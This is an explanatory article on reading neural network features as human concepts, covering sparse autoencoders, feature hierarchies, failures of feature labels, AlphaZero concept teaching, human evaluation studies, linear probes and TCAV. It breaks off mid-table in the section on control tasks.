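# Reading a neural network's intermediate features as human concepts, and what feature hierarchies add

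## Activations, features and three kinds of hierarchy

Feature interpretation is the attempt to match patterns in a trained neural network's internal numbers with concepts that people can name, such as "bird" or "legal text". It is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, and training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network responds. The weights have no labels, so people have to work out what the network has learned after it is trained.

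*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work of reading networks' features as human concepts to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn units with a readable meaning. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from language models with billions of weights. A feature here is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. A concept is a category or property that people can name and apply to new cases. Researchers who call a feature "bird" are claiming that it corresponds to that concept, and they can be wrong. Many researchers also arrange features in hierarchies, which adds a claim about how the features relate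 to one another.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and every later activation as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), so layer l applies its own function to the previous layer's output. A neuron is one position in the list. A language model produces a separate list at each layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. These lists are long. The experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use 2,304 numbers per token, read after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language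 model from Google.

A list of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1, which is also a list of 2,304 numbers. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it, and equals the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "dog" while (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it, stands for "outdoors". A photograph of a dog in a park produces the activation (2, 1). Its projection onto "dog" is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and its projection onto "outdoors" is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. These are exactly the amounts of each direction that add up to the activation. The same dog photographed indoors gives (1.2, 1.6), which projects to 2 on "dog" and 0 on "outdoors". A real network has thousands of directions, and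 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to setting a slider along each of them.

A linear classifier decides whether an input has some property by projecting the activation onto one direction and comparing the result with a threshold. A probe is usually a linear classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. In the best-known example, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

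### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Reading neurons one at a time is simpler than reading directions, but it works only sometimes, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle property connects the three, the researchers generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common that would explain the grouping. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make a network hard to follow, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

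The dog example shows one reason a neuron can respond to more than one concept. In the park photograph, the first neuron has the value 2, of which 1.2 comes from "dog" and 0.8 from "outdoors". The network keeps the two concepts perfectly separate, but both neurons respond to both concepts because the concepts' directions are at an angle to the neurons. In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect the directions to line up with the neurons. Language models pass information along a residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. One could rotate that whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have an identical model with different "neurons". There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful where a ReLU acts on each one separately.

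Most current work goes further than this and relies on two hypotheses.

**Concepts as directions.** The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. The projection of an activation onto a direction then measures how strongly that concept is present. An early sign of this came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect linear representations in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step, while most other arrangements would take several layers to decode.

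Researchers dispute how much of a network follows this pattern. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept the network uses has its own direction, is false for at least some models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells. Linear classifiers and steering provide plenty of support for the weak version, that at least some concepts have directions. But Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not among the concepts that have directions. They propose testing one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

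Their example of why this matters is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network represents the board linearly, but it distinguishes the current player's stones from the opponent's rather than black from white. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's, but only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones. The lower figures alone might be mistaken for evidence against linear representation.

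Adding concept directions together also loses their order. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum whether the sentence is "cats chase dogs" or "dogs chase cats". A network that distinguishes the two sentences must also encode which word fills which role. McCoy and colleagues found that they could closely approximate the activations of several language models by pairing each word with a role before adding. A list of the concepts in an activation can therefore be accurate and still leave out who did what to whom.

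A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), 120° apart. An input with only two units of red has the activation (2, 0), and its projections onto red, green and blue are 2, −1 and −1. The −1s are interference, meaning readings along one direction that come from a feature on another. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reading is exact at any strength, provided that only one feature is present. Adding one unit of green changes the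 projections to 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so red looks weaker than it is and green appears absent. If all three colours are present in equal amounts, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish that activation from one with no colours present.

So the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features per dimension, because the number of directions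 that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A working network shows signs of the same thing. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars. In the next layer, they found the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so the mixture does little harm.

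For large language models, though, superposition remains a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also appear without it, as the rotated dog example shows, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which they arose in networks with more neurons than they needed. Superposition also limits what a linear classifier can detect. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, each present at random in 5% of inputs. A ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers 50%, and it does no better however rare the features become. A poor score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

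### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber neurons, their directions are unknown and someone has to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write x for an activation of d numbers. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

The encoder, with weights E and offsets b, turns the activation into a code z of n numbers, where n is usually several times larger than d. The decoder, with weights D and offsets c, rebuilds the activation from the code. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

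‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its strength. Together, the two terms force each activation to be represented as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, called the dictionary.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. It has an activation value zᵢ, which depends on the input, and a fixed decoder vector dᵢ, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstructed activation when it is active. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for the SAE's entries and "feature" for what the language model itself represents, whereas earlier papers used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful because the latents may not match the model's features. Joshi and colleagues note that a low reconstruction error shows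 that an SAE has found a sparse description of the activations, but not that it is the only one.

An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of the decoder vectors at 1. Even then, the penalty makes active latents weaker than they should be. Several newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents instead of their size. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE, the type in *Gemma Scope*, learns a threshold for each latent, keeps only the values above it, unchanged, and is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents.

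*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports on a JumpReLU SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that has 16,384 latents, about seven for every number in the activation. About 38 latents are active on a typical token, and only 52% were active at all on the evaluation text. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, the language model still predicted text fairly well, though measurably worse. The SAE's training uses no labels, so a person or another language model has to name the latents.

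### Three things called a feature hierarchy

Researchers use "feature hierarchy" for at least three different structures.

One kind of hierarchy is a taxonomy, a tree of "is a kind of" relations: an owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal, so an owl is also a kind of animal. The standard source for English is WordNet. ACL's reference page *WordNet* describes it as a large lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, each expressing a distinct concept. WordNet's glossary, *WNGLOSS* (2006), calls "bird" a hypernym of "owl" because an owl is a kind of bird. These relations hold between concepts, and showing that a network reflects them requires evidence that its activations for owls, birds and animals stand in some matching relation.

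Another kind of hierarchy is composition across layers, in which a network builds complex features from simple ones, such as a wheel from edges and curves, and a car from wheels and other parts. Olah and colleagues found this in the weights of InceptionV1. Connections from the previous layers make its car neuron respond more strongly to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and to windows in the upper part. A wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car, and WordNet also records "part of" as a separate relation. Evidence for composition comes from the connections between layers, whereas evidence for a taxonomy can come from a single layer.

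The third kind of hierarchy is a tree that researchers impose on the entries of a dictionary. An ordinary SAE has a flat dictionary, which handles nested concepts badly. A general latent may split into specific ones, or fail to fire on inputs that a more specific latent already covers. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) therefore builds the nesting into the SAE. A small top level covers general concepts such as "dog". Below it, groups of entries cover more specific concepts such as breeds, and only a few groups are active on any input.

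Evidence for one of these structures is not evidence for another. A network could assemble cars from wheels and windows without having a feature for "vehicle". It could place "owl" under "bird" in one layer without having computed "bird" first, since it might compute both from the same feathers and beaks. An SAE whose design requires a tree will produce one whatever the activations are like, so the tree alone is little evidence of how the model is organized. Apparent parent-child pairs in a flat dictionary also need checking. A common test is activation coverage, the share of a child's activations during which its parent is also active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) finds that this test often pairs latents with unrelated concepts. This could happen because a latent that fires on nearly every token would pass as a parent of almost any other latent.

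## What makes an internal feature interpretable

Calling a feature "bird" is a hypothesis about when the feature is active and what it does in the network. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it makes the network fail at sums it used to solve.

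Researchers can put a reading such as "this feature means bird" to six tests:

- The feature is active only on birds. To check, they collect inputs on which the feature is active and count how many contain a bird.
- The feature is active on all birds. Here they start from inputs that contain birds and count how many activate the feature.
- Changing the feature changes what the model does about birds. They remove the feature, or steer with it, and compare the outputs.
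- The feature recurs across training runs. They retrain the SAE, or the whole network, from a different random start and look for a match.
- The feature does better than a random direction on the same measurements.
- A person who knows the label can predict where the feature is active. A language model often stands in for the person, and its success is the automated interpretability score.

These tests support claims of different strength. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer predict refusals, refusal is readable from that layer, but the layer may have no part in producing it, because something earlier in the network could cause both. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal on the prompts tested, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not hold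 on new prompts. Predicting a feature's activity from its label is the weaker kind of evidence, even when the predictions are accurate.

Retraining the SAE and comparing its latents with random directions test the method as much as the label. A latent that appears in only one of several SAEs trained on the same activations may be a by-product of that SAE's training, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random starts among the known failure modes of SAEs. But even a latent that recurs in every SAE can have the wrong label. Comparison with random directions is necessary because automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure.

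### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A feature can catch nearly every instance of a concept and still be wrong most of the time, if the concept is rare.

Suppose that 0.1% of passages are about some topic. A feature is active on 90% of the passages about the topic and on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 are about the topic, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 999 of the remaining 99,900. That makes 1,089 activations, of which 90, or about 8%, are correct. In general,

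share correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the frequency of the concept, r the share of its instances that the feature catches, and f the rate of false alarms. For 90% of the activations to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. This can hide false alarms. If a feature is active on about 90 passages that are about a topic and 999 that are not, but more strongly on the first group, the top 20 passages will all be about the topic. How much this matters depends on the use. Weak activations may have little effect on the model, and a higher threshold might remove most of them. But anyone who flagged passages whenever the feature was active would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

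*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an extreme case in a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. One latent was automatically labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it is active on 96.67% of all tokens, so nearly all of its activations must be on text about something else.

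### Features that pass one test and fail another

Some of the latents that Ronge and colleagues examined work well. One in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, is active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

A latent in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", and it is active on the word "coffee" but also on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before. The latent therefore has a consistent effect on the output, but that effect fits the letters "coff" better than the drink.

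Another latent, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, is active on "cup of poison" but inactive on "coffee" by itself, so it responds to more than drinks and also misses some of them. Steering can go wrong too. When a tennis latent was turned up slightly, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only when the latent was turned up further. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. In many of them the automatic label may be wrong, and a better label might fit the latent well.

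In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the latent. The model saw no label for the latent, so a bad label could not affect the measurement. In a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

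To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate their latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so the imitations were good and the latents were missing cases.

About 6% of the well-labelled latents fail to respond to at least half of what they should. This small share comes from a favourable sample, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the largest SAEs. Larger SAEs also did worse. The average latent was active on 92 to 94% of the new passages in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and on 85 to 87% in those with a million.

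Some neurons, or units, in image classifiers match human concepts better than random directions do, but the evidence from removing them is weaker. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues compared the image regions where individual units were active with regions that people had marked as showing a concept. The units matched the concepts better than rotated versions of the same layers did, so the match was not due to chance. Freiesleben objects that it was still very loose. An overlap (the area in both regions divided by the area in either) of 4% counted as a match, and even the best published examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Later work found that removing units lowered accuracy on a related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case.

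Freiesleben concludes that the units do not represent the concepts. The argument is stronger against single units representing concepts than against the network as a whole doing so. If many units together represent "airplane", the remaining units can compensate for the ones removed. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also make little difference, but this is a guess.

### Rival definitions of a feature

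Which of these failures matter depends on what a feature is supposed to be.

Under one definition, a feature is whatever matches a human concept. Ronge and colleagues adopt a version of this as a working hypothesis and use Freiesleben's two conditions to decide what counts as a match. The "coff" latent fails this standard outright. The definition is easy to test because people can label the inputs, but it excludes anything in the network that nobody has a word for. Joshi and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which people project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structure. They compare it to topic modelling, where people gave meaningful labels to arbitrary clusters of words.

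Under a second definition, a feature is a unit that one can intervene on with predictable effects. The "coff" latent qualifies, since suppressing it removes "coffin". Ronge and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend that safety work aim at reliable prediction and control of outputs before readable internals. However, a hard enough push along an arbitrary direction may also change the output, so an effect is informative only if it is specific. Judging whether it is specific to coffee again depends on the human concept.

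Under a third definition, a feature is anything the network uses, whether or not people can name it. Joshi and colleagues go further and define a feature as any subspace, meaning all the points reachable by combining some set of directions. Experiments must then determine whether a feature is interpretable. This definition includes features that people cannot understand, but it also includes subspaces that have no effect on anything, so researchers must show separately that the network uses a given subspace.

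People differ in what they can understand, so *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to a particular user. Suppose a model decides whether an animal is a bird from two features, "beak" and "feathers". The user can translate the model's answer into words, or translate the features into words and work out the answer without the model. If the two answers agree on every input, the model is fully interpretable to that user. If they agree on only some inputs, it is partly interpretable.

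Nobody can check every input, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a small set of concepts. They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The first set must contain every description true of all the objects, and the second must contain every object that fits all the descriptions. A feature for "bird" that misses penguins or includes bats does not meet this definition.

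### Concepts that people do not use

The third definition matters only if networks learn some concepts that people don't use, and Freiesleben argues that they do. The argument starts from the different ways a network could tell sweaters from shoes. It could rely on their shapes, which define the two classes; on other cues that people use, such as shoelaces; on the fine texture of sweaters, which is a good cue that people ignore; or on accidents of the dataset, such as the background.

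Networks learn more than accidental patterns in their training data. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to a different task with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned nothing of general use. But networks also rely on cues that people do not use, and the main evidence for this comes from adversarial examples. Adding noise too faint to see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of these invisible patterns reliably predict the right class on new images as well.

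Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. The panda example shows that the classifier responds to something people cannot see and gives it too much weight, since the animal's shape should have outweighed the texture. But the adversarial examples do not show how many such patterns there are, or whether they are concepts in any richer sense than being useful for prediction.

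Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. A concept that only a network has today could therefore become a human one if somebody learned it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations. The match may be weaker deeper inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that concepts such as control of the centre could be read from a different chess network's early layers with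 up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers may represent other concepts, or they may store the same ones in a form that the readout misses, as happened with black and white stones in the Othello network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, they took the best continuation the search found and several worse ones. They looked for a direction with few non-zero entries on which the network's activations project further for the best continuation than for the worse ones at each move. They used other positions that met the same condition as examples of the concept.

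Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder for lack of novelty, keeping only concepts whose directions they could reconstruct better from the activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games.

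The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each got a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They never saw a name or an explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
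|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the scores rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a square where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which makes possible a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose the game. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four after it.

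The results are encouraging, but there may be a more mundane explanation. "Solved" means choosing AlphaZero's move, and studying a dozen of its continuations may have made the grandmasters readier to consider strange-looking moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have settled the question, but only the student networks had one. The study also began by discarding concepts that a student network could not learn, so it provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

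The study suggests that people can learn a concept without being able to name it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common, and they describe the concept above only roughly, as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces.

### Testing people on visual features

Researchers have tested many more people on visual features. In the older design, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports results from this task for nine models and concludes that greater scale alone does not make vision models easier to interpret.

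The task is too easy. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it, replacing the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones. These reveal almost nothing about the feature, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably because they could tell what the feature was not about and rule out the wrong answer. The first model had scored higher in the original study, but the second scored higher once Colin and colleagues took these baselines into account.

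Their replacement is a pointing task. Participants see nine images that activate a feature, heatmaps of where it is active in each, and a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. They then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50%, which is chance level, and a click on the peak scores 100%.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, 2026) used the clicking task to test whether making a model's judgments more human also makes its features easier to understand. They compared DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learned from unlabelled images, with its successor DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on people's judgments of which images look alike. They took features from SAEs and analysed the clicks of 119 people.

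| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image classification test) | Agreement with human similarity judgments | Median click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Human-aligned DINOv2 | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

The aligned model scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other, but it lost seven points of classification accuracy. Its features were also confined to smaller regions and looked less rich. A small, well-defined patch is easier to point at than a diffuse one, so part of the improvement may come from where the features are rather than what they mean.

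The larger study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, covered six models and 377 participants. A standard classifier trained on labelled images had the highest click score, 86%, ahead of CLIP, DINOv3, SigLIP and DINOv2, four general-purpose models of the same size. Accuracy on other tasks did not predict the scores. The scores correlated strongly with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated (rank correlation 0.91) and with how well the model agreed with people about broad categories (0.84), such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. They did not rise with agreement about fine visual similarity (−0.41).

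That last figure seems to contradict the experiment with the aligned DINOv2, which was fine-tuned on this kind of fine judgment. A short companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, contains a likely explanation. The six models agreed with people on between 83.5% and 87.8% of the fine judgments, which is too little variation to show a clear correlation, whereas the aligned model reached 95.5%. Fine-tuning also made the features more concentrated, which could have raised the score by itself. With only six models, even the strong correlations are tentative.

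Participants in the larger study also described features in their own words and rated how confident they were. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score of the six models, and different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other model.

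## Reading concepts with probes and concept vectors

In supervised methods, researchers choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. The direction's label comes from the examples, so researchers don't have to guess it, as they do when they find a feature first and name it afterwards. But the direction may separate the examples by something other than the concept, and the model may not use it at all.

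### Linear probes, layer by layer

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled inputs, leave its weights unchanged, and record the activation h that one layer produces for each input. They then fit a linear classifier,

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row for each possible label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs they held back from training. With only two labels, this amounts to projecting h onto one direction and applying a threshold. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

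Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and trained each probe to predict the same classes. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the last.

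Deeper layers make information about the image easier for a linear classifier to extract, but they don't contain more of it. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the image but can't add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the same file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person quickly recognize the lion.

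Some of the improvement can occur even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

A probe measures whether a concept can be read from a layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended probing to measure whether the network's answer responds to the concept, a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

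Suppose someone wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept vector v is the direction of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Let a be the activation for a photograph x, and h(a) the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from it. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

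S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves slightly in the striped direction. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each neuron's activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with two neurons, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and take four photographs of zebras:

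| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so photograph C counts as much as A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. A high TCAV score means that stripes consistently push the answer towards "zebra", but it doesn't measure how strongly. The gradients differ between photographs only because the rest of the network is nonlinear. At the last layer before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so every photograph has the same gradient and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

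Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras. With 500 runs, though, even a small average difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant.

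To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the picture itself. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but their reliance on captions for cucumbers varied. The TCAV scores matched this pattern. Fifty people also tried to judge which cue mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

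The method has also found a plausible error in a medical model that graded diabetic eye disease from images of the retina. The model's score for the mild grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

A concept vector can still capture whatever usually appears alongside the concept in its examples. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. A class that responds to this vector may therefore be responding to suits rather than to CEOs.

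### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and most words nearly always have the same tag. If the activations reveal which word is present, a flexible enough probe can memorise a tag for each word and score well, even if the network has no representation of nouns or verbs.

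Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

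They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
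| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

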